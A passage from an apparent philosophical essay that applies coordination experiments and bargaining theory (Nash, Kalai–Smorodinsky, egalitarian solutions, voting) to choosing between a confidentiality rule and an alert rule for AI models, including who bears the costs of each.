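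That is encouraging for a developer that asks each group how it ranks the rules. But the remaining 20% matter more under Gaus's test, because one false veto can eliminate a rule if the developer believes it. Advocacy groups also have more at stake than players in a short experiment, and more practice at presenting their case.

### A network that must agree

Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, studied a larger group of 36 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In each of 81 games, the students had one minute to all agree on red or blue. They could change color at any time but could see only the choices of their neighbors in a network. If everyone agreed, a student with a mild preference earned $1.25 for their preferred color and $0.75 for the other, and a student with a strong preference earned $1.50 or $0.50. Otherwise nobody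 earned anything.

The students reached agreement in 55 games. When Kearns and colleagues split them into two groups of 18 with opposed preferences, they agreed in 31 of 54 games. Links between the groups helped the students agree. They did so in 14 of 18 games when most links crossed between groups, compared with 17 of 36 when links within groups were at least as common. Students who could see that others disagreed with them tried their less preferred color earlier.

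In the other 27 games, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students had the most neighbors and preferred a different color from the majority. The students agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's color. The majority usually began with its own favorite and then switched. Of the 36 students, 27 later mentioned following neighbors with many connections, or being more stubborn when they had many connections themselves.

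A few well-connected people, perhaps technology journalists or the designers of popular apps, might therefore settle the choice between R1 and R2. They would make agreement more likely, but the result would reflect their position in the network rather than how many people shared their view. If six well-connected students with strong preferences got their color against 30 who preferred the other, the whole group earned $24 instead of the $48 that the other color would have paid.

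When one side had strong preferences and the other had weak ones, students agreed on a color in 22 of 27 games, and in 18 of those 22 they chose the color of the side that cared more. They agreed in only 14 of 27 games when both sides had strong preferences, compared with 19 of 27 when both had weak ones. Neary's result that stronger preferences can hurt a group depends on players still earning something when they fail to agree. In these games they earned nothing if they failed to agree, so the side that cared less had good reason to give way.

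Stubborn students tended to earn more, as long as they were not too stubborn. The highest earner got their preferred color in 28 of the 55 successful games and accepted the other color in 27. Only five games failed because someone held out against all their neighbors for more than the last two seconds.

### Money and convictions

In these experiments, the researchers assigned each player's preferences. Kearns and colleagues reassigned them at random before every game, so a student who wanted red in one game might want blue in the next. Giving way cost that student 50 cents or a dollar. A member of the protection group who accepts R1 has to accept that an assistant will stay silent about a stranger in danger, and people who readily give up a dollar may not compromise on a conviction that this is wrong.

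Gaus's payoffs cover everything that matters to a person, not only money. The player who refuses 3 points because the partner always gets 9 may rank a mismatch above another unfair match. If so, that player considers the partner's favorite worse than no match, and the experimenter's payoff table doesn't describe the game the two are playing.

Money also makes some solutions look more natural than they would be for moral rules. Two players who alternate between 9 and 3 can see that each averages 6. The two groups' payoffs from R1 and R2 have no common unit, so turn-taking may lack the equality that makes it attractive in the laboratory.

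Most importantly, the experimenters guarantee that any match pays more than a mismatch. In Gaus's terms, they stipulate that both options are eligible, which is the claim about R1 and R2 that most needs testing. An experiment closer to his game could recruit people who already disagree about confidentiality and have them choose between a charity that protects privacy and one that runs a crisis line. The researchers would donate only if both players picked the same charity. Some people would probably prefer no donation to a donation to the other side's charity, and counting them would help test whether both options are eligible.

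### Agents with different ideas of fairness

AI agents can also face this problem when they act for different people. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who train agents separately and then let them meet. In one of its games, two agents get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they differ. An agent that maximizes the total prefers B, which gives 5 rather than 4, while an agent that puts the worse-off player first prefers S. Both principles are impartial, but if the two agents follow different ones, they will make different choices and get nothing.

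The experiments compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained apart. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained apart usually cooperated. In games like the one with B and S, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared a principle of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. Agents with no explicit principle also did much worse when trained apart, because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

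In a more complex game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some punished a partner as a cheat when it was following a different impartial principle. Stastny and colleagues therefore built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can act on several principles. Such an agent checks whether its partner is following another principle on its list. If so, it picks again from the list, and it punishes only behavior that no principle on the list would explain. These agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no principle in common.

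But a partner that accepts only one principle can exploit an agent willing to follow either, because the agent will end up following the partner's principle. The same applies to assistants that represent the two groups. Suppose a flexible assistant accepts R1 or R2 and picks at random until it matches its partner, with no penalty for mismatches, while a rigid one accepts only its own group's favorite.

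| | Protection group's assistant is flexible | Protection group's assistant is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy group's assistant is flexible** | 8, 5.5 | 6, 7 |
| **Privacy group's assistant is rigid** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, so flexible agents move the conflict back to the people who decide how flexible to make them.

### Language models

Language models did badly in the first tests of this game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-player games for ten rounds each, giving them the payoffs and the history of play as text. The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma family, where looking after one's own score is rewarded, and worse in games that required coordination.

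In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 faced a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, so it failed to match the program whenever the program chose the other option. Relabeling the options or changing the payoffs did not fix this. GPT-4 predicted the program's moves correctly from the fifth round as a player and from the third as an observer, but it did not act on its predictions. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in the sixth round.

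*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in February 2025 on a game with payoffs of 10 and 7 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, in five languages, with instructions to be "cooperative" or "selfish". All the models matched more often as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost every time and OpenAI's model matched moderately often, but Mistral Large still mismatched fairly often and Llama 3.1 405B still largely failed to coordinate.

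Coordination dropped sharply when the models were told to be selfish, although a selfish player in this game should still prefer getting 7 to getting nothing. The models seem to have treated "selfish" as a reason to insist on their favorite option. They may also have relied partly on knowledge of textbook games. When Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about survivors of a plane crash, the models still identified the game when asked.

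Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are a poor guide to how current assistants would play. Even results from current models would be weak evidence about R1 and R2, because a model in these games plays for points that a researcher assigned, and the public's reasons for accepting a rule don't affect its choice. GPT-4's failure to alternate is no evidence that people who value confidentiality would refuse to take turns with people who value rescue.

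The tests are more relevant to agents that interact, as when an assistant that follows R1 passes part of a task to another company's agent. A model that matches well with its own copies may still fail to match a different model. *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) describes a game with more players than chairs, in which each player picks a chair and wins only if nobody else picks it. Players can take turns losing, or the same players can lose every time, and either pattern can persist once everyone expects it. In preliminary tests, leading models gave different answers about which chair to pick. Two companies' agents could therefore each follow a workable convention and still fail to coordinate with each other.

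## Who bears the cost of the rule that prevails

Once a population settles on R1 or R2, one group has to live under its second choice. The distributive cost of a common rule is what a group gives up when its top-ranked rule is not chosen. Under R1, the protection group gets 4 instead of 7, a loss of 3. Under R2, the privacy group gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. Chance, a developer's head start or the size of a group can decide which group loses out, and that group may reasonably ask whether the result is fair.

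### Measures that disagree

People could compare the two outcomes in several sensible ways.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | Better rule | Better rule after doubling the protection group's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 14 | 13 | R1 | R2 |
| Largest loss to either group | 3 | 4 | R1 | R2 |
| Payoff of the worse-off group | 4 | 6 | R2 | R1 |
| Product of the payoffs | 40 | 42 | R2 | R2 |
| Largest proportional loss | 43% | 40% | R2 | R2 |

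A utilitarian would look at the total, and Rawls's parties would look at the worse-off group. The privacy group can defend R1 by pointing to the total or the largest loss, and the protection group can defend R2 with any of the other measures.

The last column shows how much the comparison depends on the arbitrary size of each group's unit. After the doubling, R2 has the higher total (20 against 18) and its largest loss to any group is smaller (4 against 6), but the worst-off group does better under R1 (8 against 6).

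Comparing totals or losses requires both groups' scores to share a unit. Comparing the worse-off groups also requires a common zero. If the protection group's scale started 3 points higher, that group would get 7 under R1 and 10 under R2. The worse-off group would then have 7 under R1 and 6 under R2, instead of 4 and 6, so R1 would become the better rule for the worse-off group.

Neither the product nor the proportional loss requires the two groups' payoffs to be in a common unit. In this game, both select the rule whose losing group keeps the larger share of its best payoff. That rule is R2, because the privacy group keeps 60% of its best payoff under R2, while the protection group keeps 57% of its best under R1. But these percentages depend on what having no rule is worth and on the gaps between each group's payoffs. If the protection group valued R1 at 5 rather than 4, its ranking of the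 outcomes would stay the same, but it would keep 71% of its best payoff under R1, and both measures would select R1.

Gaus's rankings contain none of this information. They show only each group's first and second choices, and with Alf and Betty's payoffs the two rules tie on every measure. Ganghof reports that Gaus considered and rejected a norm of "meta-fairness", which would require the outcomes of social evolution to satisfy everyone's standards to a fair degree. Such a norm would be hard to justify to everyone, because people who disagree about R1 and R2 can also disagree about how to measure fairness.

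### Bargaining over the odds

A lottery, like the biased coin described earlier, can divide the loss more finely than a choice between two rules. If the lottery picks R1 with probability h, the groups' expected payoffs are 6 + 4h and 7 − 3h. Bargaining theory, which John Nash founded in 1950, offers several ways to choose h. All of them use the possible payoffs, and most also use a baseline, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. Here the baseline is zero for both groups.

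*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies bargaining theory to fairness in machine learning and compares the theory's main solutions. For R1 and R2, these solutions give the following results.

| Solution | Condition | Chance of R1 | Privacy group | Protection group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal gains over the baseline: 6 + 4h = 7 − 3h | 1/7 (14%) | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| Nash | Largest product of gains: (6 + 4h)(7 − 3h) | 5/12 (42%) | 7.67 | 5.75 |
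| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each group's best payoff: (6 + 4h)/10 = (7 − 3h)/7 | 14/29 (48%) | 7.93 | 5.55 |
| Equal loss | Equal losses from each group's best payoff: 4 − 4h = 3h | 4/7 (57%) | 8.29 | 5.29 |

For the Nash solution, the product equals 42 + 10h − 12h², which peaks at h = 10/24.

The egalitarian solution strongly favors R2, giving R1 only a 14% chance, because the protection group can never get more than 7 and the privacy group already gets 6 when R2 is certain. Its weakness is that it requires both groups' payoffs to be measured in a common unit. If the protection group's payoffs were doubled, equal gains would require an 80% chance of R1. The equal-loss solution has the same weakness, and the doubling would lower its chance of R1 from 57% to 40%. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would not change.

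Nash derived his solution partly from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. If a regulator forbids any lottery that gives R1 more than a 75% chance, R1's chance under the Nash solution stays at 42%. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it falls from 48% to 38%, because the privacy group's best possible payoff drops from 10 to 9. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a group's best possible payoff should affect its share.

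*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) explains the idea behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: if both players could in principle get everything, both deserve an equal share. It adds that the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people prefer something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky. This laboratory preference is a reason to expect less resistance to that division, but it doesn't make the division fair.

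### Vanderschraaf's case for equal gains

Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution as a principle of justice in *Strategic Justice*. Unlike Nash, he treats a way of dividing things as a convention that people can learn, in *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018). He objects that theories which derive a division from ideal rationality require the bargainers to know too much and give disappointing results. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, for example, two people take turns making offers, and Vanderschraaf points out that when a third person joins, the bargaining can end in any efficient division.

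In Vanderschraaf's own simulations, bargainers learn from experience what others tend to claim. They can learn many conventions for the same problem, but he concludes that two are likely to stand out, one giving everyone an equal share of the good and the other an equal gain in payoff. When these differ, the equal-gain convention tends to prevail. He thinks this supports comparing payoffs between people and may help explain the wide appeal of Aristotle's principle that shares should be proportional to worth.

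Dividing the chance of winning equally between R1 and R2 means tossing a fair coin, whereas equalizing the groups' gains gives R1 only one chance in seven. The privacy group would probably press for the coin, and it could fairly object that nobody has shown that its 10 and the protection group's 7 are on the same scale.

Vanderschraaf's critics mostly accept his doubts about the Nash solution but are less convinced by his egalitarian alternative. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) reinforces his criticism of three common arguments for the Nash solution, then points to potential weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian one. Another criticism concerns Baseline Consistency, a formal requirement of his theory. If people accept this requirement only where an egalitarian sense of justice has already evolved, the theory has less to offer a society whose members disagree about morality.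 Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, contends that the requirement is plausible only because of principles that come before any convention of justice. If so, justice can't be wholly a matter of convention, and the egalitarian solution needs its own moral argument.

These objections matter more for AI rules than for dividing a cake, because the privacy group and the protection group have different values and so are unlikely to agree on what counts as an equal gain.

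### Threat advantage

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite accidentally exposed a further problem with the baseline in a 1955 lecture. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighboring flats, and they have the same hour free each evening. Each most wants to play alone. If they can't agree and both play, Matthew still prefers the noise to silence, but Luke would rather have silence. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 27 evenings out of 43 and Luke on 16. Vanderschraaf calculates that the Nash solution would give Luke even less, one evening in 14.

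Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that Matthew does better only because he can put up with the noise, and that giving people shares according to their "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Rawls held that bargaining produces a fair result only if its starting point is morally acceptable.

Suppose many members of the privacy group can afford private therapists, so an unpredictable assistant troubles them less. Having no rule is now worth 3 to them instead of 0, and nothing else changes.

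| Solution | Chance of R1 with baseline (0, 0) | Chance of R1 with baseline (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 14% | 57% |
| Nash | 42% | 79% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 48% | 57% |
| Equal loss | 57% | 57% |

The privacy group gains under every solution that uses the baseline, even though its members value confidentiality no more than before. The equal-loss solution avoids this problem because it doesn't use the baseline, but it requires a common unit for comparing losses.

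Rawls's complaint is especially strong here because people can change the baseline. A developer decides how badly its assistant behaves while the groups argue. A group that expects to cope better with confusion also has a reason to prolong it, or to pretend that it can cope. Before using any of these solutions, a developer would need to defend its choice of baseline to the group it disadvantages.

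### People with nothing to bargain with

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, examines what Vanderschraaf's theory implies for people who can't bargain at all. Vanderschraaf calls people vulnerable if they can't add to what a society gains from cooperation through their own efforts. He has in mind young children, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. If justice is only a matter of mutual advantage, society seems to owe them nothing, and Vanderschraaf accepts that a theory with this result would not be a proper account of justice.

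Vanderschraaf's answer adapts a game that Sugden based on British workers who took up a collection whenever one of them fell ill. A worker who refused to give would lose their good standing, and the others would refuse to help them until they contributed again. Vanderschraaf adds members who can fall ill but can never contribute, and the rule can treat them as always in good standing. Suppose there are 11 members, one of whom falls ill each week, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient. Contributors still gain on average if up to four members can't contribute. They also have no incentive to refuse help to a vulnerable colleague, provided they expect the scheme to last, because they would lose their own insurance.

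Sugden agrees that this could be a stable convention but denies that it is mutually advantageous, since no self-interested person would have made such a deal with someone who could offer nothing in return. He thinks people would extend the scheme out of humanity, and that general rules naturally reach beyond the cases they were made for. Once everyone follows the extended rule, they come to see following it as a moral obligation. He doubts that it matters whether anyone calls this justice.

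Who a rule harms matters more when a developer chooses the rule by bargaining. When a user describes hurting a small child, that child doesn't use the assistant and can't refuse to cooperate with a rule. The child's interests affect the bargaining only because other people care about them. If members of the protection group cared less about such children, and their payoff from R1 rose from 4 to 6, every solution in the table would give R1 a better chance. The Nash solution would choose it outright, though the child would be in just as much danger. Bargaining can't correct for this, so any protection for the child has to come from a limit on what the parties may agree to.

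### Judging rules together

A developer's specification contains many rules, and a group that loses on one may win on another. Suppose the groups also disagree about memory. Under a keep-record rule, the assistant remembers signs of danger from earlier conversations so it can notice if a user is getting worse. Under an erase rule, it forgets them when the conversation ends. The protection group has more at stake here, so the groups swap roles from the original example, and the payoffs are (4, 10) for keeping the record and (7, 6) for erasing it.

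If each group's payoffs on the two issues simply add up, there are four possible packages.

| | Keep the record | Erase the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep-private rule (R1)** | 14, 14 | 17, 10 |
| **Alert rule (R2)** | 10, 17 | 13, 13 |

A developer that protected the worse-off group on each issue separately would choose R2, where the lowest payoff is 6 rather than 4, and would erase the record for the same reason. The payoffs would be (13, 13). Both groups would do better, with payoffs of (14, 14), if each got its way on the issue it cares about most. The assistant would then remember signs of danger but tell no one.

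This comparison doesn't require a common unit, because each group prefers 14 to 13 on its own scale. Each group must only be able to weigh one issue against the other. All four rules survive the Pareto principle when people judge each issue alone. If the public applied the principle to packages, it would remove the combination of R2 and erasing, because both groups prefer the (14, 14) package. All four bargaining solutions also select that package without a lottery. Rawls applied his concern for the worst-off to the basic structure of society as a whole, not to one rule at a time.

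The payoffs in such a trade may not simply add together, since a record of danger signs would worry the privacy group much more if the developer might later start sending alerts from it. The trade may also not last, because once R1 is secure, the privacy group can reopen the question of memory and try to raise its payoff from 14 to 17. Finally, the trade requires the same people to be on the same side each time. A parent might want alerts and also want the assistant to forget what their child told it, in which case neither group represents that parent.

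A trade that is fair between groups may not compensate the individuals who lose by it. If an alert would have saved someone, that person gains nothing when a record helps somebody else a year later.

### Compensation

The group that gets its favorite rule could instead compensate the other group for some of its loss. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has examined a similar case, the spread of English as a common language. When one group learns another's language, both can communicate but only one has made the effort. Van Parijs thinks this is unjust unless the groups share the cost of learning, and argues that the ratio of benefit to cost should be the same for both.

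To apply his test to R1 and R2, suppose the groups could pay each other in a unit worth the same to both. A common rule would be worth 10 to the privacy group and 7 to the protection group if neither had to give anything up. R1 imposes a cost of 3. For the ratios to be equal, the privacy group must bear 10/17 of that cost, or about 1.76, which it pays to the protection group.

| Common rule | Without compensation | With compensation |
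|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10, 4 | 8.24, 5.76 |
| R2 | 6, 7 | 7.65, 5.35 |

With compensation, both groups do better under R1, because R1 has the higher total and the payments divide it between them. The groups would no longer have a reason to prefer different rules, though they could still argue about the size of the payments.

However, English speakers may not owe anything. *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* replies to Van Parijs that taking a benefit without contributing is unfair only if people cooperated to produce it, whereas English speakers benefit from what millions of others chose to learn. By the same reasoning, the privacy group would owe little if R1 spread because people separately adapted to it, but more if the two groups had negotiated a common rule and the protection group had agreed to give way. Free-riding might still be objectionable for a different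 reason if, as Van Parijs believes, global justice requires a common language.

Money also seems a strange remedy for the protection group's complaint. Its members object to R1 because of what they think strangers deserve, and paying them would do nothing for a stranger in danger. Some might see the payment as a bribe. Compensation in kind would fit their concern better. Under R1, a developer could pay for crisis lines and have its assistant connect willing users to a person. Under R2, it could fund a confidential service for people who won't speak to an assistant that might raise an alarm. The developer is a natural source of the money because it benefits from having a rule that both groups accept, and having it pay avoids the need to work out what each user owes.

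### Exemptions

An exemption reduces the burden on the people whom a rule would hurt most. Someone who has escaped a violent family may rank R2 below having no rule, since an alert could tell a relative where they are or what condition they are in. In Gaus's terms, this ranking removes R2 from the eligible set. If R2 included a secure exemption for people in this position, they might no longer have reason to reject it, so an exemption can keep a common rule in the eligible set.

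Exemptions make the rule less useful to other people. A sister who hears nothing can be less sure that her brother is safe, because he may be exempt. If people meet at random and a share e of them are exempt, the protection group's payoff falls from 7 to 7(1 − e). With 2% exempt, it gets 6.86, a small loss in exchange for keeping R2. If more than 3/7 of people (about 43%) were exempt, the group would prefer R1 for everyone.

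If the developer grants an exemption to anybody who asks, R2 becomes a personal setting, but if it demands proof of abuse, many of the people who most need the exemption won't get it. The exemption must also be invisible to others, because a violent relative who learned of it would know that the user had something to hide.

Exemptions from R1 work the other way. A developer could promise confidentiality except where a child is in immediate danger. The privacy group might accept that exception but still worry that the developer would add others later.

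### Choosing by vote

Voting lets people who disagree about fairness decide without first agreeing on a measure. Gaus preferred to require more than a simple majority. He argued that a legislature can mistakenly pass an unjustified law or fail to pass a justified one, and that the first mistake is worse because coercion always needs a justification.

Ganghof accepts Gaus's starting points and argues that they lead to majority rule. Gaus held that political inequalities need a conclusive justification. On his account, equality requires that it make no difference which voter casts which vote and that no proposal have a built-in advantage. Requiring a larger majority favors the existing arrangement, and reasonable people can reject the arguments for such a requirement.

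Gaus and Ganghof disagree about when the coercion happens. For Gaus, passing a law more or less completes the coercive act. Ganghof suggests that a law authorizes coercion, which continues for as long as officials enforce the law, so an old law needs as much justification as a new one. A rule that makes all change difficult would also make it hard to cut an 80% tax to 20%.

The same would happen with an AI rule. If R2 were already in force and any change needed a two-thirds majority, a privacy group that made up 60% of the public could not replace it with R1, even though R2 is more intrusive. If neither rule were yet in force, neither group could reach two thirds, and both would be left without a rule.

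Gaus also accepted that people who want to be free to do something that harms others must justify it. Ganghof argues that this undermines a general bias against regulation, because once people agree that there is harm, those who oppose intervening bear the burden of proof. This principle is hard to apply to the assistant because the privacy group will say that alerts harm users by exposing them, while the protection group will say that silence harms people in danger. Since each group can claim that the other bears the burden, a procedure that favors neither has some appeal.

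Majority rule works poorly when the same people always lose. In the example with two issues, a privacy group with 60% of the votes would win both, and the result would be (17, 10), although the (14, 14) package would be much more even. Ganghof makes an exception for such structural minorities, so his argument for a simple majority is strongest when the winners and losers change from issue to issue.

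Gaus later left the selection of a rule to history, without requiring that the process be fair. Ganghof replies that voting and social evolution can work together. People may accept a rule with an unfair history if they have a fair way to change it, even one they rarely use. Without one, some may come to prefer having no rule, because of how this one came about. A developer that simply imposed R1 could thus make it ineligible for people who would have accepted it after a vote.

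Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the case for letting affected people, not experts, decide what rules AI systems follow. One common argument is that large groups tend to get the right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and are each more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum object that voters rarely meet these conditions, that experts could appeal to the theorem too, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. The theorem therefore can't help choose between R1 and R2 if, as Gaus thought, neither is better from an impartial point of view.

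Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that a vote could prevent some people from illegitimately coercing others through an AI system. This argument requires that an assistant's rules can coerce its users, that the coercion is illegitimate without a vote, that a vote can legitimize it, and that leaving the decision to experts could not prevent the same wrong. The claim about coercion is easier to defend for R2 than for R1, since an alert acts on a user who may have objected. It is also easier to defend if users have no other assistant to turn to. Steingrüber and Baum suggest pairing expert judgment and public input with safeguards against monopoly.

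### Who pays under a real rule

The groups' payoffs represent what their members care about, but much of the harm from an AI rule falls on particular people. Some of them lead neither group and have never expressed a view.

| Person | Possible cost under R1 | Possible cost under R2 | Say in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in danger | Nobody who could help finds out | Loses control over who knows | Can choose a product or setting, if well enough to do so |
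| User who is not in danger | Very little | A stranger reads a private chat, or a relative gets a false alarm | Can choose a product or setting |
| Friend or relative | Learns too late | Has to respond, perhaps without knowing how | Often none |
| Person the user talks about | A real threat against them stays secret | A false accusation reaches someone else | None |

Most of the people harmed under R2 may be users who were never in danger. Suppose a million people use an assistant and 1,000 of them are in serious danger. An automated detector flags 80% of those 1,000 and 1% of everyone else, producing 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. If every flag led to an alert, about 93% of alerts would be mistaken. Human reviewers could remove most of these errors, as OpenAI's are meant to do. If they dismissed 99% of the false flags, only about 100 mistaken alerts would remain. But reviewers would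 have read the private conversations of 9,990 people who were in no danger, and the detector would still have missed 200 people who were.

R1 harms far fewer people, but they may lose much more and are less able to complain. A user who receives an unwanted alert knows whom to blame and can switch to a rival product, whereas a family may never find out that an assistant had information about a danger and kept it private. A developer that judged its rule by complaints would hear mostly about the harms of R2.

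A vote among users would not fix this, because it would leave out the friends who receive alerts and the people whom users describe. Steingrüber and Baum define the democratic approach broadly enough to include everyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. A developer could ask a random sample of the public, which would include many people who might receive an alert. The developer would have more trouble hearing from a young child or from someone whose abuser controls their phone, so someone else would have to speak for them. If R1 were under discussion, that representative would have to be free to say that it burdens the people they speak for too heavily, even if both groups had already agreed to it.
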